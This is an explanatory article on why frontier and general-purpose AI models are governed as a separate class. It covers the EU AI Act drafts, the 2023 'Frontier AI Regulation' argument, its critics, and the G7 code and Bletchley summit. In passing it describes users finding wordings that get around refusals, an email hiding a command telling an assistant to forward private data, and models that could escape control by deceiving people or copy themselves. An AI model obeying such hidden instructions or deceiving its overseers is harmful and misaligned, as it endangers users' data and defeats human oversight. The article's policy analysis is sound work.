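# Why frontier and advanced general-purpose AI is governed as a separate category

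## Before 2023: rules sorted by how AI is used

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments single out these models because they might have capabilities that could cause severe harm. The G7 and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies that coordinates economic policy) use the term "advanced AI systems", while the European Union's AI Act defines a legal class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Since 2023, these labels have identified the few models, and so the few companies, covered by special duties or promises.

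Between 2019 and 2022, governments sorted AI by what people used it for, so a program that ranks job applicants got more attention than one that recommends songs. This approach suits most AI well and remains the basis of EU AI law, but it was hard to apply to models that aren't built for a particular use.

### What a general-purpose model is

An AI model is a trained program. A developer runs a learning algorithm on data to produce a large file of numbers, called parameters, which turn an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions through which people use it, and one model can be part of thousands of systems. In a chatbot, for example, the system includes the web page, the filter that blocks certain answers and the permission to search the internet.

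For most of the 2010s a model did one job. A bank that wanted to predict defaults trained a model on old loans, and that model was useless for anything else. To train a general-purpose model, a developer has it guess missing words in text. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, so the data can include much of the internet. Guessing well requires many other skills, and a company can then adapt the model to a particular job with a little further training, or just with written instructions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, and it could take up a new task from a plain description. According to Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, nobody had trained it for that ability or expected it.

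More than 100 people connected to Stanford University wrote that report, and they coined the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They had considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it doesn't convey that such a model is unfinished and that someone must still adapt it before it can do a job. EU lawmakers later used the phrase, and much of their trouble came from the fact that these models are unfinished.

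The Stanford group worried about two features, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that models gain abilities in training that nobody designed, so even the developer lacks a full list of what a model can do or how it fails. Homogenisation means that many systems share the same base model. By 2021 almost every leading language-processing model was adapted from one of a few base models, and Google Search, with its 4 billion users, drew on one of them, BERT. Improvements and defects in a base model therefore spread to all its adaptations at once. Bommasani and colleagues were inconsistent about how reliably defects spread. They wrote in one passage that adapted models "might inherit" the base model's biases, and in another that adapted models inherit any flaw "blindly".

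### What switches a rule on

A law needs a trigger, a fact that brings a person or company under it. A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants. A model-based rule applies when a model has a certain property, usually the amount of computation used to train it. A developer-based rule applies to certain companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year.

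In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for rules based on the developer rather than on the use or the model. Use-based rules let developers experiment without a licence, but may still hurt them, since a hospital or bank that faces paperwork for using AI will buy less of it. Model-based rules put the burden on the firms that train models rather than on their customers. But the technical properties these rules rely on go out of date, and a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software and computing power around it. Supervising the developer avoids some of the need to keep up with these changes, much as American law supervises banks and insurers as firms because their products change so quickly. However, developer-based rules can miss a small company with a dangerous model.

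Ball and Ramakrishnan confine their proposal to the frontier, leaving aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces. Most of the systems lawmakers were considering in 2019 were narrow, and for those it is hard to find a better trigger for regulation than how the system is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general one, or more. For example, a crude scoring program can harm mortgage applicants by wrongly turning them down, however little computing power went into it.

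### The first wave, 2019 to 2021

The OECD's member governments adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

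They apply to AI systems of every kind and to everyone who builds or runs one, each according to role and context. A developer, a software vendor and a hospital all have to manage risk, and what that demands of them depends on the setting. None of the five turns on how capable a model is. (In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that systems which generate content count.)

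UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted. It covers much more ground and organizes much of it by policy area, such as education, health, culture, the environment and work. The provision closest to a prohibition again concerns how AI is used. The member states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

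By then the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a binding law that would regulate AI by use. Its draft AI Act of April 2021 took its method from older fields. In the 1990s British officials, facing complaints of over-regulation, began to rank firms and activities by the risk they posed and to divide regulators' time accordingly (Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). European meat inspection and Australian bank supervision now work similarly. A risk-based regulator decides who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, then assesses each activity and assigns it to a category that determines how much scrutiny it gets.

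The Commission sorted AI systems into tiers by their "intended purpose", the use that the provider states in the instructions and sales material. The provider is, roughly, whoever puts the system on the market under its own name. The top tier was a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. The high-risk tier covered safety parts of products like lifts and medical devices, plus systems used in listed sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. Chatbots and deepfakes fell into a limited-risk tier, where the main duty was to tell people that they were dealing with a machine or looking at a fake. All other systems faced no new duties.

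These texts have different legal force. The Commission's draft was for an EU regulation, which binds companies directly and comes with fines. Most international work on AI relies on weaker tools. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but states negotiate slowly, those that dislike the terms stay out, and a treaty usually reaches companies only once each party has passed its own law. Soft law, which includes the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, cannot compel anyone or punish a breach, but it can be agreed quickly and adopted widely. The OECD's expert group first met in September 2018, ministers adopted the text the following May, and in June the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it. A technical standard is a written procedure for tasks such as assessing a risk or documenting a dataset, at a level of detail that diplomats and legislators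 rarely reach. It is voluntary until a law or contract requires it, and it has no authority to settle how much risk a society should accept. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on two of these, the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894.

### One model, three products

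Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it over the internet. Three other companies build on it. One makes a tutor for schools, another makes a tool that screens job applications, and the third makes an assistant that suggests ways for chemists to make a given compound.

The hiring tool is easy to classify as high-risk because employment was on the Commission's list. The company that sells it has to run a risk-management process, write technical documentation, check the tool against the law's requirements, enter it in an EU database, and keep the paperwork for ten years.

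An AI tutor's tier depended on what it did. In education, a system counted as high-risk if it decided who got into a school or marked students' tests. A tutor that explains algebra and sets practice questions does neither, so its maker would only have to make sure that pupils know they are talking to a machine. If the company added a feature that marks exams, the product would become high-risk, even though the model inside had not changed.

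The chemistry assistant falls in the bottom tier because laboratory chemistry was not on the list of high-risk uses, so at most the chatbot notice applies. The governments' redraft of November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), would have exempted the assistant entirely if its maker had built it solely for scientific research. Yet this is the product whose misuse could kill the most people, since a model that can plan the synthesis of a medicine may be able to plan that of a poison. Providers had to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only if their system was high-risk, and a system became high-risk only through its intended purpose. Because no vendor would intend the assistant to help make a nerve agent, the danger of that misuse did not make it high-risk.

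Suppose training has left the model with a tendency to misjudge English written by non-native speakers. The tutor underrates some pupils' explanations, the hiring tool ranks some applicants too low, and the chemistry assistant misreads a question about a hazard. Only the hiring company has a legal duty to find and manage the problem. It can rewrite its instructions to the model, correct the scores, or have a person review rejections. Bommasani and colleagues think a model that can produce toxic text may be tolerable if those who build on it take proper precautions. But the hiring company cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, and its fixes apply only to its own product. The developer could fix all three products by correcting the model itself, but a strictly use-based law would not require it to.

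Barrett and colleagues recommend instead that each organisation take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or far more than others in the chain. In the example, the developer would test for the language bias and for help with chemical weapons. The hiring company would check whether the scores make sense for the job on offer, which the developer cannot do because it does not know the job. The example therefore supports adding duties for developers, but gives little reason to remove the existing duties on how AI is used.

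Even if every company were willing, assigning a tier would still be difficult, because it means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Fry, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate either quantity. A model whose future uses are open and whose developer does not fully know its abilities looks like a clear example. Bommasani and colleagues had made much the same point from the engineering side, observing that it is easier to reason about the effects of a specific system on specific users than about those of a model that others might adapt for unforeseen purposes.

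### Exempt, covered in full, or a class apart

The Commission's draft had no article on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament summarized the draft as proposing "a single future-proof definition of AI". Seven months later, the member governments were rewriting that definition and adding a title for general-purpose systems.

Slovenia, which then chaired the governments' negotiations, proposed an exemption for general-purpose systems. Under Article 52a of the Council of the European Union's November redraft, selling or using such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who then used it for a purpose the Act covers, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on the duties, whether or not they had modified it. The same rules would apply to open-source systems. The original developers "should cooperate, as appropriate", but this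 wording was in a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, and Article 52a did not require them to cooperate.

There was a decent argument for this. A law that regulates systems by their purpose cannot be applied until someone gives the system a purpose, and a developer can hardly certify a hiring tool that does not exist yet. But this approach caused the mismatch in the hiring example, where one company had the legal duty and another had the means to fix the system. The draft's concept of "general purpose" was also very broad and did not separate powerful models from weak ones. It covered speech recognition, translation, pattern detection and question answering, so an ordinary dictation program and GPT-3 belonged to the same class.

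Covering these systems in full would have reversed the presumption, so a model that could serve as a hiring tool would have had to meet the requirements for hiring tools. The governments mostly adopted this approach in the common position they agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. General-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted those requirements to them. A developer could avoid this by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, in good faith. The position put duties on the companies able to fix a model, but it still defined danger by the list of uses. The chemistry assistant would still not have counted as high-risk, and a modest translation model could have faced the same requirements as the largest model on the market.

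The remaining option was to set separate duties for general-purpose models, regardless of how people later used them. Bommasani and colleagues had sketched what such duties might contain, though as advice to researchers rather than a proposal for law. Developers would test a model on a representative set of the tasks others might use it for and publish the results, much as makers of metals and plastics issue data sheets without knowing what their customers will build. The European Parliament took up the idea of separate duties in 2023. The final Act of 2024 included them, along with a compute threshold to identify the most capable models.

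## The 2023 argument for separate rules, and its critics

In July 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating over general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a detailed case for separate rules for the most capable ones. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have to follow such rules. Not every author endorses every claim, according to a note on the first page. They were worried about cases like the chemistry assistant. They thought that rules for sensitive sectors such as policing can be valuable, but would probably miss some of the most severe harms that a general-purpose model could cause.

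### What counts as frontier AI

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. The threats it covers are large-scale physical harm and worldwide disruption of essential services, whether intended or not. Its examples are models that could let a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, produce and spread disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or escape human control by deceiving people.

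The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000, including some known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would deal with such a system under other laws, because whoever builds one can foresee the harm and is easier to hold liable.

The definition includes the word "could" because many of the proposed duties apply before anyone has tested the finished model. In 2023 the authors did not think any model on the market was dangerous enough to qualify, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might be. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a rough first test, and admitted that their definition was still too vague for a law. Some of them would have preferred to leave danger out of the definition and cover any project that aims at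 new and broad capabilities. A regulator could then decide whether the law applied without first judging how dangerous the result might be.

### Why rules on use come too late

The authors give three reasons why a regulator should not wait until someone puts a model to a sensitive use.

Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers have seen such jumps in unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. No developer can test for every skill, and a model can also gain abilities after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and a model does much better when given a calculator and a search engine. Years after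 OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

Misuse is also hard to prevent after a model is deployed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusal. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary text. For example, an email that looks innocent to its recipient might contain a command for the recipient's AI assistant to forward private data. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as whether a company or a propagandist is asking for a persuasive paragraph.

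Finally, capabilities spread through open release, imitation or theft. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse a model than to build one. Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, in February 2023 and gave its weights (the trained parameters) only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that such copies fall short of the original. Outsiders took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

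### Standards, reporting and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks. Governments would first bring together developers, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives to write safety standards, which could later become law. Under these standards, developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, and would let outside experts examine it. The results would determine how the developer could release the model. A developer could freely release a chatbot with school-level knowledge of biology. An assistant that helps design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them would need strong safeguards. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should keep it secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it. Developers would repeat a lighter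 assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model.

The second block is registration and reporting. Regulators need to know who is training which models, so developers would disclose information about their models and how they build them, auditors would check it, and the law would protect employees who report dangers.

The third is a way to make companies comply. It could start with voluntary certification. A stricter version would give a public authority the power to fine developers or name them publicly, and the strictest would require a licence. A licence to release a model would work like the approval of a medicine. A licence to develop one is less common in other fields, but American law requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and requires most laboratories holding certain pathogens to register and accept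 inspections. The paper treats development licences as a serious option because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies use their models internally before selling them.

### The argument in steps

The paper does not number its premises, but its argument comes to this:

1. Some coming general-purpose models could make severe harm possible that people could not otherwise cause.
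2. Nobody can reliably predict or detect the dangerous capabilities in advance.
3. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse.
4. The capabilities soon spread to people whom no regulator can reach.
5. So rules that apply only when someone uses a model in a listed sector come too late or bind the wrong people.
6. Few companies can afford to train such models, so a regulator can find and supervise them beforehand.
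7. These companies will not take enough care voluntarily.
8. Preventing such harm is worth some cost to innovation, competition and freedom, even before anyone has proved the danger.
9. Governments should therefore place special duties on the developers of these models, from training onwards.

Step 5 follows from the first four, and step 9 is the conclusion. The authors defend step 8 the least, though they insist that uncertainty about the best form of regulation should not delay action.

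Other reasons for a separate class don't depend on the claim about severe danger. One is that a fault in a base model appears in many products at once. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put a huge number of computers at risk because so many used Intel and ARM-based processors. Another is that duties should fall on whoever can repair the fault, which in the case of the biased hiring tool was the developer. Anderljung and colleagues add that smaller firms can build products with more confidence if someone upstream has dealt with such problems.

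Harm also crosses borders, since people can download a model or use it over the internet from almost anywhere. A developer could respond to strict rules by moving to another country. The paper proposes regulating the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based, because companies will still want those customers.

The arguments about copied faults and repair apply to a somewhat different class of models. A fault spreads widely when many companies build on the same model, and a popular model is not necessarily the most capable one. Someone concerned mainly with shared faults would therefore define the class by how widely a model is used.

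### Which reasons would justify a licence

A licence makes sense when punishing a company after the harm would be useless because the damage is too great or irreversible. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder methods look inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive, but that governments could already begin work on standards and reporting.

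| Reason | What it supports by itself | Does it support a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities arise unexpectedly | Testing and reporting, before and after release | Only with evidence that the unknown capabilities could be severe |
| Misuse is hard to prevent | Monitoring, incident reports, power to restrict access | Only if restricting access afterwards would come too late |
| Capabilities spread | Protection against theft | Yes, if the harm could also be severe |
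| Few developers | Nothing, though it makes every duty easier to enforce | No |
| One fault enters many products | Documentation and warnings to customers | No |
| The developer can repair the fault | A duty to report and correct it | No |
| Harm crosses borders | Shared information and compatible rules | No |

The case for licences therefore depends on two premises, that these models pose severe dangers and that their spread cannot be reversed. Someone who rejects the first premise can still support transparency and a duty to correct known faults, to protect the companies that build on them.

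### The word "frontier"

Some critics object to the term "frontier AI" itself. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) argues for rejecting it altogether. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay on Schneier on Security, warns that the metaphor could give AI companies permission for conquest and exploitation, as the idea of a frontier with land for the taking did for people in American history.

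The word "frontier" also has a commercial history. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety standards and shares information with governments (*Advancing frontier AI safety and security*). When the British government published the agenda for its November 2023 summit on frontier AI, Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible innovation and was due to attend, complained that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda". Nerlich (2023) quotes him in *Frontier AI*, which traces the term's origins.

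LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that the choice of terms matters because it affects what lawmakers put on the agenda and how well they can enforce the resulting rules. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* finds "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, but warns against governing only those models.

The name "frontier" would be easy to change, and the EU's law does not use it. The metaphor's more practical problem is that it suggests danger depends on being ahead. A model that can help make a weapon remains just as capable after a better one comes out, and by then more people may have it. Anderljung and colleagues' main definition avoids this problem because it refers to dangerous capabilities. The problem applies more to the alternative some of them preferred, which focuses on projects that push beyond existing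 models.

### Premise 1: how much danger the models add

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model that explains how to grow a pathogen adds little risk if a library book explains it as well.

Their framework for measuring it has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Suppose the worry is that an open-weight model will help criminals write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would attack whom and how. The second and third steps are to describe the phishing that already happens without such models and the existing defences, such as spam filters. The fourth is to gather evidence of what the model adds.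 The fifth is to assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and the sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons, scams and disinformation, and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. They concluded that researchers disagreed about open models partly because they had analysed different parts of the problem under different assumptions. They judged the marginal risk low in some cases where earlier technology offered evidence, such as the use of models to find software flaws automatically. For several others they found only weak evidence, so the danger may be small or may not have been measured properly. They expected the answers to change as models and defences improved, and tests since 2024 have added new evidence.

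In the 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues had already accepted the principle, writing that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could do without the model. They and their critics would therefore make the same comparison, but they differ more on what a government should do while it lacks the results.

The framework also has a narrower purpose than the 2023 definition because it deals only with deliberate misuse. A low score would not rule out accidents or models that evade control. The result also depends on the baseline. Comparing an open model with a closed one helps to decide whether to publish the weights, but deciding whether the whole class needs special rules requires a comparison with the tools people had before. If a regulator compared each model only with its predecessor, many small increases in risk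 could add up to a large danger without any single model failing the test.

### Premise 2: whether anyone can see the danger coming

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether skills appear suddenly, but their premise doesn't depend on sudden appearance. A developer could miss a skill that grew gradually, because nobody had thought to test for it or because users later found a better way to bring it out.

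Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, accept that risks are hard to identify in advance but draw the opposite conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread slowly and stayed under human control. They argue that if nobody can foresee the risks, rules that depend on foreseeing them will work badly. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. That includes early-warning systems, better cyberdefence, more technical expertise in government and legal protection for researchers who look for faults.

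The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but thought that emergent capabilities set AI apart and justified government limits on what companies may sell. They replied in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, citing the history of cybersecurity. Automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited greatly from these tools, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

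This is good evidence about harms that people can repair. A company can patch its software after an attack, but a pandemic would kill people before anyone could fix the weakness that caused it. Kapoor and Narayanan would prevent a biological attack at points other than the AI model, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and payments to trusted experts who look for gaps. How far a government can rely on these measures depends on how difficult the remaining steps are, and a more capable model might make some of them easier.

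### Premises 3 and 4: misuse and spread

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and think no technical advance is likely to change this. Each step in a phishing attack can look innocent, from reading someone's public profile to drafting a persuasive message. Only the attacker knows how the steps fit together. They would therefore concentrate on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They grant that training a model to refuse hinders casual attackers.

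Anderljung and colleagues also support defences outside the model and mention DNA screening as an example. But they would let a bad test result stop a release, and that power is useful if safeguards fail. A phishing filter reduces the damage from a model already in use, but it cannot help a regulator decide whether to allow the release of a more dangerous one.

The critics also accept that advanced models can spread, but they dispute what follows from this. Kapoor and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights and that users can train away a model's safeguards, but they weigh these risks against the benefits of openness, including outside research, local processing of sensitive data and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting access cannot work for long, because the techniques are widely known, costs keep falling and criminals ignore licences. Efforts to control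 nuclear weapons could at least rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To stop this spread, they say, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even online access, and would need more power with each new technology.

If that estimate is right, capabilities spread even faster than Anderljung and colleagues feared in 2023, and a licence gives defenders less time. A three-month delay could still be useful, but only if somebody spends it preparing. Security researchers often keep quiet about a software flaw until the company responsible has a patch, and Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be similarly cautious before publishing dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves allow that voluntary tests before release, done well, could give defenders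 a head start.

### Premise 6: few developers, and who gains from the rules

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies on training remaining expensive. They would put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks if millions of people could build such models. Falling costs therefore seriously threaten this premise, although a capability that becomes cheap next year may still be limited to a handful of companies now.

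Critics charge that separate rules favour incumbents. If only licensed companies may build the best models, they face less competition, and more products come to depend on each model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when worms spread through Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran the same software. Licensing could therefore worsen one of the problems used to justify a separate class, which is that a model's faults are copied into the products built on it. It would also mean that only the few licensed companies' own staff had the access needed for the best safety research.

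The 2023 paper itself warns that licences could centralise power, that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up serving them, and that governments could abuse their new powers. It suggests supporting smaller developers, exempting models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, drawing on independent experts, and making officials wait before they work for companies they supervised. These precautions are sensible, but none removes the basic advantage of a company that already holds a licence.

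Some of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't make them false. The objection is also much weaker against reporting duties. If only the largest developers must publish test results, the rule adds no compliance costs for small competitors.

### Premise 7: whether companies would do it anyway

Here the critics partly agree with the paper. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety while other people were harmed, until regulation made the companies pay for the damage. They expect the same from AI, but want each sector's regulator to deal with it. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. The threat of losing a licence mattered, but the licence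 was for running cars on public roads, and no regulator had to approve the model inside them.

Self-driving cars are an unusually easy case because people can see a crash and know which company caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that blame is far harder to assign with social media, where regulators have been slow to act. The same difficulty could arise with a general-purpose model that contributes a little to many harms.

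Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues object in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* that governments' measures were badly out of proportion to the problem they said they were solving. Governments described generative AI as a turning point in history, then settled for voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes. This is not a reason to abandon a separate class, but it suggests that having one can make weak measures look stronger than they are.

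### Premise 8: present harms and the price of precaution

The best-known objection is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and calls these the real threat. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) adds that researchers have spent significantly less time on near-term harms than others have on discussing AI's benefits and risks.

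Anderljung and colleagues reply that current harms need urgent attention and that their rules would be one part of a wider programme. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends thinking ahead as long as people stick to futures they can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. Neither reply shows that attention is unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens, which is some evidence against a simple trade-off. But that count doesn't show whether a narrower debate would have produced better laws on, say, facial recognition.

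The Consumer Federation of America (2025) raises a related objection about the breadth of the category, arguing that a chatbot for children and an algorithm that sets prices need different rules. Like the hiring example, this supports keeping rules on how AI is used. Developers can still have duties of their own, provided that the law doesn't make them responsible for choices that only the businesses using their systems can make, a mistake Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

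Their deeper disagreement with the 2023 paper is about when a government may restrict people at all. They think nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They argue that a government should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In 2026 they gave three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be.

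A licensing law passed by a legislature would have the first two marks, since it would act on anticipated harm and fall on developers rather than criminals. A duty to register and report has them too, but restricts developers far less. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the American government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s as a historical example. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide, but after courts and later governments relaxed the rules, it became the basis of online banking and shopping.

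*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by oliviahelens, concedes that they may well be right about jobs over the next decade but argues that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. That possibility may justify monitoring AI closely, but it doesn't show which restrictions would help. The legal review site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against restrictions does not extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes.

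### What evidence could settle

Most of the premises are factual claims. Researchers can measure what a model adds by giving it to one group of volunteers, giving another group only web search, and comparing how far each gets with a harmless version of a dangerous task. They can test a developer's foresight by comparing what it reported before release with what users discovered later, and test safeguards by trying to break them. The spread of capabilities is the easiest to track, because researchers can count the months until an open-weight model matches a leading closed one. They can survey training costs to see how many companies can compete, and compare a company's conduct with its promises.

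Loss of control is harder to study, but Narayanan and Kapoor think research might still resolve the uncertainty about it. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, in their view, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. The asteroid comparison works for the question of whether a given model deceives its testers, but less well for a future class of models, because developers have not built them yet and can still choose how to.

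Step 8 is mainly a value judgement. Evidence can show a rule's drawbacks and how many people a danger threatens, but people must still decide how much freedom to give up for protection, how to weigh a wrongful arrest today against a possible attack in ten years, and how bad a harm must be to count as severe. They must also decide where to place the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to restrict a technology, while Anderljung and colleagues are willing to act before the evidence is complete. Either approach can lead to mistakes that are hard to reverse, because nobody can recall published weights and governments are usually slow to give up new powers.

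The two sides can agree on reporting without settling this, since reporting restricts developers little and produces much of the missing evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research among the points both sides agree on, and in 2026 they were still waiting for the US federal government to act on any of them.

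## The G7 code, the OECD's company reports and the AI summits, from autumn 2023

In one week of autumn 2023, governments issued two texts that treated advanced AI as a separate category. On Monday 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the UK, Italy and Canada, joined by the EU) issued a voluntary code for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems". On Wednesday 1 November, 28 countries, including China, and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed a non-binding declaration on "frontier AI". The G7 code became the basis for a scheme under which companies publish reports through the OECD. Bletchley was the first in a series of summits that also led to a network of government testing bodies.

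### How the two texts define the class

G7 leaders began work on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. The code is for developers of the "most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". This wording includes no numerical threshold or other test, so each company has to judge for itself whether its system is among the most advanced. Because the code is voluntary, nobody can overrule the company's judgment.

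*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines frontier AI relative to other models. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". It also covers narrow AI that reaches this level and could cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow systems out, so the drug-discovery program that generated toxic molecules falls outside their definition but might meet the one the governments agreed at Bletchley.

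The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, the class keeps growing, because ordinary models eventually overtake that year's leaders. If it refers to whatever day someone applies the definition, a model leaves the class once its rivals pass it, a weakness the frontier metaphor shares. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, companies signed commitments that compare a model with "the most advanced models" and omit both "today's" and narrow AI. That favours the second reading, which suits a promise about models a company has yet to release but would be a poor basis for rules on models already in circulation.

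The Bletchley governments said they had singled out these models because they were worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also thought the risks were hard to predict, since nobody fully understood what the models could do. These reasons are close to the first two steps of the 2023 argument for separate rules. The G7 leaders referred only to "recent developments" in advanced AI, though their code listed the dangers under the first of its 11 actions.

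### The eleven actions

The first two actions are about finding and reducing risks. Developers should test a system at several points before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. After release they should watch for faults and misuse, for example by offering prizes to people who report weaknesses. The G7 listed the risks that developers should look for:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
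- offensive cyber capabilities
- harm to health and safety, including through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- disinformation and other threats to democracy and human rights
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

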